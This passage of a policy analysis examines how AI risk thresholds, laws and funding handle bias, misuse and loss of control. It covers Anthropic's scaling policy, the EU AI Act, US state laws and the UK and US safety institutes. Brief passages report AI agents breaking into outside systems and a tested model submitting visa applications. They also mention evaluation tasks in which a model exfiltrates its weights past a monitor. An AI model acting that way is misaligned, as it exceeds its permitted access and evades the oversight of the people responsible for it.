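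| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | People rely on a system so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Anthropic rates the risk "low", up from "very low" in February |
| Automated research | AI can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI-driven research doubles the pace of AI progress | Anthropic says it has met this, based on the models it expects |

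A model can cross these thresholds in any order, and Anthropic has had to deal with several at once. Between May 2025 and November 2026, it acted on the first threshold as a precaution, declared the fourth met, and became less sure about the other two. Two of the thresholds concern misuse, one concerns loss of control, and the remaining one, automated research, can make both worse, so the different kinds of risk have overlapped.

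The threshold for misaligned systems also depends on how people use a model, so a company could cross it without training anything new, by giving an existing model access to more sensitive systems. Anthropic changed that rating because of events as well as its models' abilities. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents, in which its models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic also disclosed an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, then its best public model, and said it had no plan to release the internal one.

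Cyberattacks have no threshold. The March 2025 version put them on a watch list without a fixed trigger, and the current table omits them. As Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report covers autonomy, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Yet the first large-scale misuse was AI-led hacking. Setting separate thresholds avoids having to guess the order in which risks will arrive, but still requires guessing which risks to include.

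### Biology and the slow trial

The weapons thresholds show how hard it is to tell when a risk begins, even for a company that can test its own models. Anthropic's testing methods differ greatly in speed. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran automated tests, had experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and ran "uplift" trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it.

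Models now pass most of the biology tests that Anthropic can run quickly, so the company can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either, presumably because a model can answer questions about a laboratory procedure without being able to help a novice carry it out. Anthropic calls this uncertain position the "zone of ambiguity".

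To get better evidence, Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. For example, a six-month trial of Mythos 5, which came out in June 2026, would have ended after Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 came out.

Slow trials can confirm that a risk has arrived, but they are poor at showing that it has not. If a trial finds that an old model gives novices real help, the finding stays relevant because more capable successors would probably help them too without safeguards. A finding of no help is reassuring only about the old model, which people are about to stop using.

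The evidence on novel weapons is thinner. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the novel weapons threshold, and in the documentation for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, it held its judgement "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the same judgement for Mythos 5.1, notes that this judgement depends on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of for this threshold, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May 2026.

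The evidence also doesn't support a single date for when the risk from known weapons began. This mattered little for Anthropic's own safeguards, because filters that add a few per cent to running costs are cheap enough to switch on early. The ambiguity did more damage outside the company, where Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. It found that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case".

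### When research speeds up the other risks

Anthropic includes automated research on its list partly because it could speed up the threats covered by the other three thresholds. Anthropic warns in the policy that if AI greatly accelerates AI research, "all of the threats listed above (and more)" could develop very quickly.

The policy defines a doubled pace as the amount of progress in one year that would normally take two. If a normal year makes the combination of computing power and algorithms 9 times as effective, a year at double pace makes it 81 times as effective. (Doubling the productivity of researchers is a weaker condition, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.)

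Suppose, with invented numbers, that novel weapons become feasible after two years of progress at the old pace, and a catastrophic loss of control after six. The table shows when each would arrive if the pace stayed the same, doubled immediately, or started at the old rate and then doubled every year.

| Pace of progress | Novel weapons | Loss of control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | Year 2 | Year 6 | 4 years |
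| Double the old pace | Year 1 | Year 3 | 2 years |
| Pace doubles every year | Year 1.3 | Year 2.4 | About 13 months |

The two risks still arrive in the same order, but the time between them falls by almost three-quarters. This is a bigger problem when defences take years to build. If a defence against loss of control takes four years, work on it can wait until year 2 at the old pace. If the pace doubles every year, that work needed to begin more than a year and a half ago, so a planner who got the order right could still start far too late.

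One reply is that AI speeds up the defences too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives some evidence for this. In February 2026 the company aimed to find ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty scheme, which pays people to find such flaws. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027, but it met the goal in October 2026 with an automated system. Laboratory trials, legislation and secure buildings seem unlikely to speed up by as much, so compression is probably most dangerous for risks whose defences depend on them. Compression also matters less for bias, which never required very capable models.

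Whether the acceleration has begun is itself disputed, and Anthropic has had to revise the definition repeatedly. In April 2026 it clarified that a doubling referred to overall progress, not to researchers' productivity. In July it clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but the actual pace is steady or slowing. It excluded this case because a steady trend might continue as it is, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of self-reinforcing acceleration.

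Anthropic's latest *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August and covers the period to mid-July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes its finding that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated from the company's own figures that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not. METR had been more critical of the previous report, from February. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

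METR then investigated the acceleration directly. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the change, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the investigation, thought this evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

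In its 10 November filing, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its general pace of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns only that model, not the company's overall progress.

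The definition allows Anthropic to rely on expectations, which seems wise because benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic has admitted that it noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

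The tests have the same problem as those in biology. The blogger at ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning models score too high for the tests to separate them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are also getting harder to measure in public models. With a range as wide as 1.3 to 3, nobody can tell 1.97 from 2, yet that difference can decide whether a rule applies even though it hardly changes how dangerous the situation is.

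### Capabilities instead of dates

Unlike a timetable, if-then commitments work in whatever order the capabilities arrive, so nobody at Anthropic had to predict in 2023 that the weapons safeguards would be needed in 2025. The commitments can also push a company to develop safeguards faster. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with METR to develop the idea, describes this as one of the original goals: if a company says it can't safely train a model without certain protections, its staff have a strong reason to build them. Anthropic says its policy spurred it to develop better classifiers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some laws now require developers to publish one.

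But a promise with no date still has to allow for lead time, so its trigger must go off early. Anthropic originally required a buffer, which was meant to ensure that its tests gave warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in scale short of the threshold. At the growth rates Amodei gave the Senate, 6 to 20 times a year, that meant between seven months and a year of notice. The notice would be half as long if growth were twice as fast.

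Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine its size. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Dropping the buffer left the plan without a definite lead time. The weakened autonomy checkpoint, which calls for faster preparation, partly fills that gap.

Deferring the later safeguards also had a drawback. Anthropic expected from the start that it could not build some of them alone, and hoped that by the time it needed them, the danger would be widely recognized and governments would help. But the thresholds proved ambiguous and governments moved slowly. If the company had tried to specify ASL-4 in 2023, it would probably have gotten much of the detail wrong, as it predicted. But it might have learned sooner which safeguards needed other people's cooperation, and those take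 the longest to put in place.

The effect is visible in the research threshold. Under the March 2025 version, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would have required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop states from stealing it. In the current version, comparable security is a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" such recommendations unilaterally. Its own plan at this threshold is to pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour, assess its models' alignment systematically, and submit its risk reports to outside review. (The November determination rests on expected models, so even the old wording might not have required ASL-4 security yet.)

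*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, cautiously supports the rewrite. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. It welcomes the roadmap and risk reports as more transparent, though they still rely largely on self-reporting, and it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In its view, whether the update does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how competitors react.

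GovAI is right that a promise that can't be kept protects nobody. But the revisions suggest that if-then commitments can't fully replace forecasting. They suit defences that one company can build within months of a warning, such as filters on a model's output. For defences that take years or need governments, someone has to forecast when the capability will arrive and start work before any threshold is close.

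The original promise to pause has also narrowed. The current version requires Anthropic to delay its models only if it has a clear lead with a model that crosses the research threshold, or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Anthropic can still choose to pause at any time, and it did so in part on 30 November 2026, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

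The pause applies to releases, not development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he argues for slowing it down and wants legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Withholding a model from release mostly protects against misuse by outsiders. According to the policy, the near-term danger from misaligned systems is greatest inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training and testing of its successors. An unreleased model can still do that. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish a separate framework on the pace of development.

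## The order in which AI laws take effect

Unlike if-then commitments, laws usually come with dates. Legislators wrote AI rules in roughly the order that the staged framing would presumably suggest, with bias first, then misuse, then loss of control. The European Union (EU) proposed rules for uses such as hiring and policing in 2021, and governments turned to catastrophic misuse and loss of control between 2023 and 2026. But the rules are taking effect in closer to the reverse order. By December 2026, developers of the most advanced models had been under a legal duty in the EU for 16 months to assess severe risks, while the EU's main rules on biased hiring software would not take effect for another year.

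### From uses to models

When the European Commission proposed an AI law in April 2021, it sorted AI by what people would use it for. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, lists the categories as unacceptable, high and limited risk. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses outright and apply most of the requirements to high-risk ones, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores people for credit or helps the police judge evidence. Makers of such software would have to check their data for bias, keep records and make sure a person could oversee and stop the system.

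This scheme had no obvious place for a model without a particular use. The same language model can rank CVs, draft a poem or answer questions about viruses, and only ranking CVs would have been high-risk under the 2021 plan. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, were still working on the text. They added a chapter on general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for leaving these models to codes of conduct, but the negotiators agreed on binding duties the following month.

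The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates systems mostly by their use and models by their capabilities, on separate timetables. Every provider of a general-purpose model must, for example, document it. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning severe harms that could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

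### The timetable before and after the Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU changed some of the AI Act's dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table combines the dates in the Omnibus with those in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rules | Apply from, as first enacted | Apply from, after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
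| Eight bans, including social scoring and some crime prediction | 2 February 2025 | No change |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | Not in the Act | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
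| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under the original timetable, the duties for general-purpose models began 12 months before the rules on hiring software. The Omnibus widened that gap to 28 months. However, the Commission could not fine general-purpose providers until 2 August 2026, the day the hiring rules were originally due to start. The EU had therefore planned to start enforcing both at once, and the Omnibus created a 16-month gap in enforcement.

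Because of the bans, not all of the oldest harms have to wait longest for rules. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists several bans that concern unfair treatment, including those on social scoring and on using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics. These have applied since February 2025, before any duty on general-purpose models. The EU acted first on what it considered the worst kinds of unfair treatment, but left ordinary ones, such as biased CV sorting, almost until last.

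The Omnibus lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and weakness against attacks among the problems that the high-risk rules address. The rules also require that a person can interrupt the system, which is a modest defence against loss of control. The delay therefore postpones some protection against all three risks, though only where people use AI for one of the listed purposes.

Many high-risk systems will be exempt from the rules even after December 2027. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and its maker can keep selling new copies of the same model. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay exempt indefinitely if nobody altered it much. Hiring software changes often, though, so the exemption probably matters less there than for equipment whose design rarely changes. Systems intended for public authorities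 must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### What held up the high-risk rules

In the Omnibus, the legislators gave two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, the maker of a hiring tool has to work out for itself how much testing for bias is enough, and may get it wrong.

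There is good evidence that the standards were late. European Parliament Research records that in May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The original plan would have given companies about 16 months to apply the standards before the rules began. Postponing the rules by 16 months would have restored that interval only if the standards had been ready by August 2026, so the delay is not suspiciously long.

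The first standard took 41 months. The EU had started work too late to meet its own deadline, even though this was the risk with the longest record. Evidently, a defence against a familiar harm can also take years to build, although lead time is usually used to argue for early work on distant dangers.

The European Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The Commission initially wanted the high-risk rules to start some months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with a final date in case they never were. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, so the rules will start in December 2027 whether or not the standards are finished, unless legislators postpone them again. Parliament said in its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026)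 that it wanted the standards and support measures in place before the rules started. It passed the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

Industry also wanted a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, publicly asked the Commission to delay the rules for two years. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that businesses were worried about the August 2026 date because there were too few standards and guidelines. The lack of standards and the pressure from industry are therefore hard to separate as causes of the delay, since the first was industry's best argument. The politicians who backed the Omnibus also had economic aims. The Council's statement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* presents it as a way to simplify EU rules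 and as part of a plan for a single European market.

But industry pressure does not explain why the EU delayed one set of rules and not the other. The companies' letter had also asked for a pause on the duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission refused. Not everyone who wanted lighter regulation thought the Omnibus provided it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time.

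General-purpose models have no standards, so missing standards don't explain the difference either. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It relied instead on a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that describes how a developer can meet its duties. The Code was due by 2 May 2025 and also came out late, on 10 July, but the duties still began on time about three weeks later.

Ease of enforcement probably made the difference. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and a single body, the European Commission's AI Office, supervises them. The Commission reports that most of these companies signed the Code and that the AI Office has been talking with them about compliance since 2025. The AI Office can now demand access to a model, ask a company to withdraw it, or impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, but it prefers to try talks first. The high-risk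 rules apply to far more companies and depend on authorities in 27 countries. Some of those authorities were not ready, which the Omnibus cites as a reason for the delay. It is an inference that the small number of developers helped the other duties keep their date, though it seems a fairly safe one.

The new ban on sexual images is further evidence that rules can take effect quickly when they need little preparation. The regulation that postponed the hiring rules by 16 months brought in this ban about four months after publication. The ban needs no technical standard for its central case, an app whose purpose is to undress people in photographs. For systems that could produce such images but aren't designed to, the law requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, which will be harder to judge. The ban still came after the first real incidents, since people had been posting AI-made celebrity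 pornography since 2017.

### Several severe risks in one assessment

The Code of Practice has a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. It names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

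The first two are mainly risks of misuse, and manipulation could come from a person or from the model itself. A developer has to consider all four risks for each model before releasing it. For each risk, it gathers evidence, tests the model, describes how the harm could happen, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. It then compares the result with limits it set in advance. If any risk is above its limit, the developer should not go ahead until it has reduced that risk, and a good result on weapons can't make up for a bad one on loss of control. The developer sends the AI Office a report covering all of this.

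This procedure doesn't depend on the order in which the risks arrive. A company can't put off assessing loss of control until it has finished assessing weapons. The list also includes cyberattacks, which have no threshold in Anthropic's current safety policy. But developers set their own limits for acceptable risk, so requiring them to assess four risks at once doesn't guarantee strict assessment.

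Under the Code, developers define levels of capability at which a risk becomes more serious. Unlike if-then commitments, the Code also requires them to estimate when they expect to build a model that passes the highest level they have reached so far, though the estimate can be a range of dates. If their estimates are honest, the AI Office will get some warning of the need for defences that take a long time to prepare.

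The Code's requirements on bias are weaker. Its first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but it is not among the four listed in the final version. Signatories must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so they may assess discrimination, but they don't have to do so in every case. The drafters could reasonably point to the Act's high-risk rules, which cover discrimination, but the postponement of those rules leaves a gap until at least December 2027.

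### Colorado and California

Colorado's AI law of May 2024 required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination when using AI for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, addresses catastrophic risks from AI.

The Colorado law never took effect in its original form. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, reports that its start date moved from February 2026 to 30 June 2026. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked the law's enforcement on 27 April 2026. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, with a start date of 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, could also delay the replacement.

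The replacement is also weaker. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out that companies no longer have a general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. They have to be open about automated tools that materially influence an important decision, keep documentation and respect certain consumer rights. A new provision cancels contract terms that would shift the cost of a company's own discrimination onto somebody else, according to Holland & Knight (2026). This could matter in disputes like Derek Mobley's with Workday, in which a software vendor says its customers make the decisions.

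Colorado offers direct evidence of industry pressure. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between groups that wanted more consumer protection and groups worried about the cost. Many people in the technology industry feared that the 2024 law would drive companies out of the state, and the federal government also opposed it. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes even the law's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, calling it "pretty aggressive" and saying he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of" his time. He presumably meant the politics, since a British regulator had documented the same kind of harm in the 1980s.

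California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after Newsom signed it. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Like the European Code, the law covers misuse and loss of control together. Large developers must publish how they manage these risks, report on new models before release and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

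California's SB 53 has a 1 January start date because most of the state's new laws take effect then. It was also fairly easy to comply with, since leading developers had already published safety policies and the law mainly required them to keep doing so and to follow those policies. Colorado, by contrast, was asking a wide range of ordinary employers, lenders and landlords to examine software they had bought.

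Comparing California's three months with the 31 from Colorado's first signature to its new start date exaggerates the difference, however. Colorado retreated after passing its law, so its retreat appears as missed dates, while California's fight over an ambitious law came before the governor signed anything. In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophes and let the state sue them if they didn't. Many technology companies campaigned against it. Newsom vetoed it exactly a year before he signed SB 53, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. Counting from the passage of SB 1047, California took about 16 months to get a weaker law into effect.

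### The White House accord

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act. On 29 September 2026, leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies are to have internal controls on their models, a dedicated team to run the controls, an outside auditor to check them, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The controls should track what models can do in sensitive fields such as biology, check their alignment with safety requirements, and block them from launching cyberattacks. These commitments again cover both misuse and loss of control, but none of those the article describes concerns discrimination.

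The accord set no dates at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to convene the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone had audited a model.

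The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives loss of control more prominence than one might expect, given that Amodei had called the risk distant in 2023. One purpose of the controls is to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had accessed systems in this way earlier in the year.

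Those incidents may have caused the accord, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. There is better evidence for what caused the next step, the task force's first action. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force acted because an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

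The deadlines are probably also short because the accord requires little. Deutscher notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A government can ask six willing companies to hire an auditor without waiting for standards, regulators or courts.

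### Whether anyone assumed a sequence

The next table shows how long after signature or entry into force each set of rules first applied, or is due to apply.

| Rules | Main target | Signed or in force | First apply | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk uses | Bias and unreliable systems | August 2024 | December 2027 | 40 months |
| Colorado, including the replacement | Bias | May 2024 | January 2027 | 31 months |
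| EU general-purpose models | Severe misuse and loss of control, among others | August 2024 | August 2025 | 12 months |
| EU ban on sexual images | Misuse | July 2026 | December 2026 | 4 months |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Misuse and loss of control | September 2026 | December 2026 | 3 months |

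Of the six cases, the two slowest to take effect are those aimed most directly at bias. Six cases are too few to establish a general pattern, and the difference in timing may have more to do with how many organizations a rule covers than with the risk it addresses. Rules about bias apply to many workplaces and banks, while rules about severe risks mostly apply to a few developers.

Direct evidence that legislators assumed AI risks would arrive in sequence is hard to find. In the original AI Act, EU legislators explained that the bans came first because those risks were unacceptable, and that the general-purpose duties came early because the models and their adoption were advancing fast. Neither reason depends on which harm is oldest. In the Omnibus, they gave practical reasons for the delay and called the detection and correction of bias a "substantial public interest". They also let more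 companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to test their systems for bias, although no company has to. In California, the experts whom Newsom consulted after his veto advised in 2025 that policy should draw on prediction and modelling as well as observed harm, which is close to the opposite of waiting for each stage to arrive.

Legislators may feel less urgency about bias because older laws already cover some of it. Mobley is suing Workday under discrimination law much older than the company's software. Since 2018, EU data protection law has restricted important decisions that a computer makes alone. In California, the civil rights regulator's new rules on bias in automated hiring tools took effect in October 2025, three months before SB 53. But the European Commission considers existing legislation insufficient for AI, partly because it is often impossible to find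 out why a system made a decision. In the United States, the executive order on disparate impact has also weakened some of the older protection.

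## Where public money, grants and research effort go

In the known figures for 2025 and 2026, misuse and loss of control both receive large sums, often from the same budget. Bias, supposedly the first stage, has little money of its own. If most funders had seen loss of control as a later stage and spent less on it for now, bias and misuse would have received nearly all the money.

### Britain's institute and bias

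The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

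Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He left bias to other programmes in his department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI. Most of the letter is about misuse, including weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Near the end he wrote that the government should think about future security risks as well as current ones, and he counted risks from "the models themselves" among the future ones.

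For misuse and loss of control, this is close to the staged framing. But Kyle did not use it to postpone anything, since he added that the country should not ignore risks from the models. He gave the work on bias to somebody else, but did not suggest that bias had faded.

That arrangement works only if somebody else has the money. The government offered up to £400,000 in total when it opened the Fairness Innovation Challenge in October 2023. AISI's budget for 2025/26 was £66 million, 165 times as much, according to the spending plan Kyle's department published in October 2025 (DSIT, 2025). The ratio overstates the imbalance, because equality and data protection regulators also deal with bias, and checking a hiring tool costs far less than testing a leading model for help with weapons. But a competition that funds a few projects cannot replace a permanent team.

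Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. That was mostly true, but the institute reported in early 2024 that its first tests had found models producing biased outcomes. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes one critic, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society.

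### What AISI works on

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, meaning research abilities that could also help someone build a weapon
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems
- societal resilience, which covers what happens as advanced AI spreads through the economy
- human influence, such as manipulation

The first three concern misuse, and the fourth mainly concerns loss of control. None focuses on bias, although work on societal resilience could touch on it. The autonomous systems team borrows hazard analysis methods from nuclear power and aviation. It has also built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while doing a legitimate job and without alerting another AI system monitoring it.

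The UK's AI Security Institute works on misuse and loss of control at the same time. In a post about technical solutions, it advertised jobs in one team that counters misuse and two that counter loss of control. Its first grant scheme offered up to £200,000 for research on either risk, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

AISI's budget has been less steady than its agenda. In October 2025 DSIT planned to give the institute £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, enough "to maintain current operations". This was a 9% cut before inflation, at a time when the models were improving quickly. A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI, equal to half of the £240 million planned over four years, but did not specify the period it would cover.

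The same announcement included more money for specific defences against misuse. The Treasury put £165 million into protection against biological threats, £60 million into AI-powered cyber defence and £70 million into a centre that will look for weak points in important computer systems. This totals £295 million, about two and a half times the extra money for AISI. These sums don't measure how the government weighs misuse against loss of control, because AISI's share pays for both and a biosecurity laboratory is expensive to build.

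### The Alignment Project

AISI's clearest spending on loss of control is the Alignment Project, which gives outside researchers grants to study alignment, or how to get AI systems to do what people intend. The project began in July 2025 with £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 it had £27 million, of which £5.6 million came from OpenAI, one of the companies whose models AISI tests.

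According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, researchers at 466 institutions sent in more than 800 applications for funding, and about one in 13 succeeded. One grant is helping LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, build an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect. Another pays economists at Yale and MIT to study which rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control. A third funds a Stanford team that is trying to make the outcome of training easier to predict. These are slow, basic projects, which make sense only if the funders think the lead time is long and want to start early.

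A one-off funding round is a poor fit for work with a long lead time, though. In February the UK government promised a second round for the summer of 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August the AI Security Institute was instead saying in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though other academic grants would follow. So the scheme was closed to new applicants in the summer when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

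By the end of November, the British government no longer treated loss of control as a risk for the future. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, though this "remain[ed] highly uncertain". AISI also warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The next day Burnham promised to put human control of AI at the centre of Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records that he also ordered an investigation into a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he thought AI tools had enabled. He was dealing with both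 risks on the same day, twenty-one months after Kyle's letter.

### The American institute

The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, less than four months after Britain renamed its own institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called CAISI "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that Lutnick wanted it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look into foreign influence through AI systems from rival countries.

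Both governments moved their institutes towards national security but explained the move differently. Kyle presented it as a sharper focus on the most serious risks. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security and promised that they would no longer limit innovators. In an opinion piece, *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a choice between reducing long-term risk and moving fast. CAISI's day-to-day role may have changed less than the language, since NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses it, still described it as industry's main government contact for testing.

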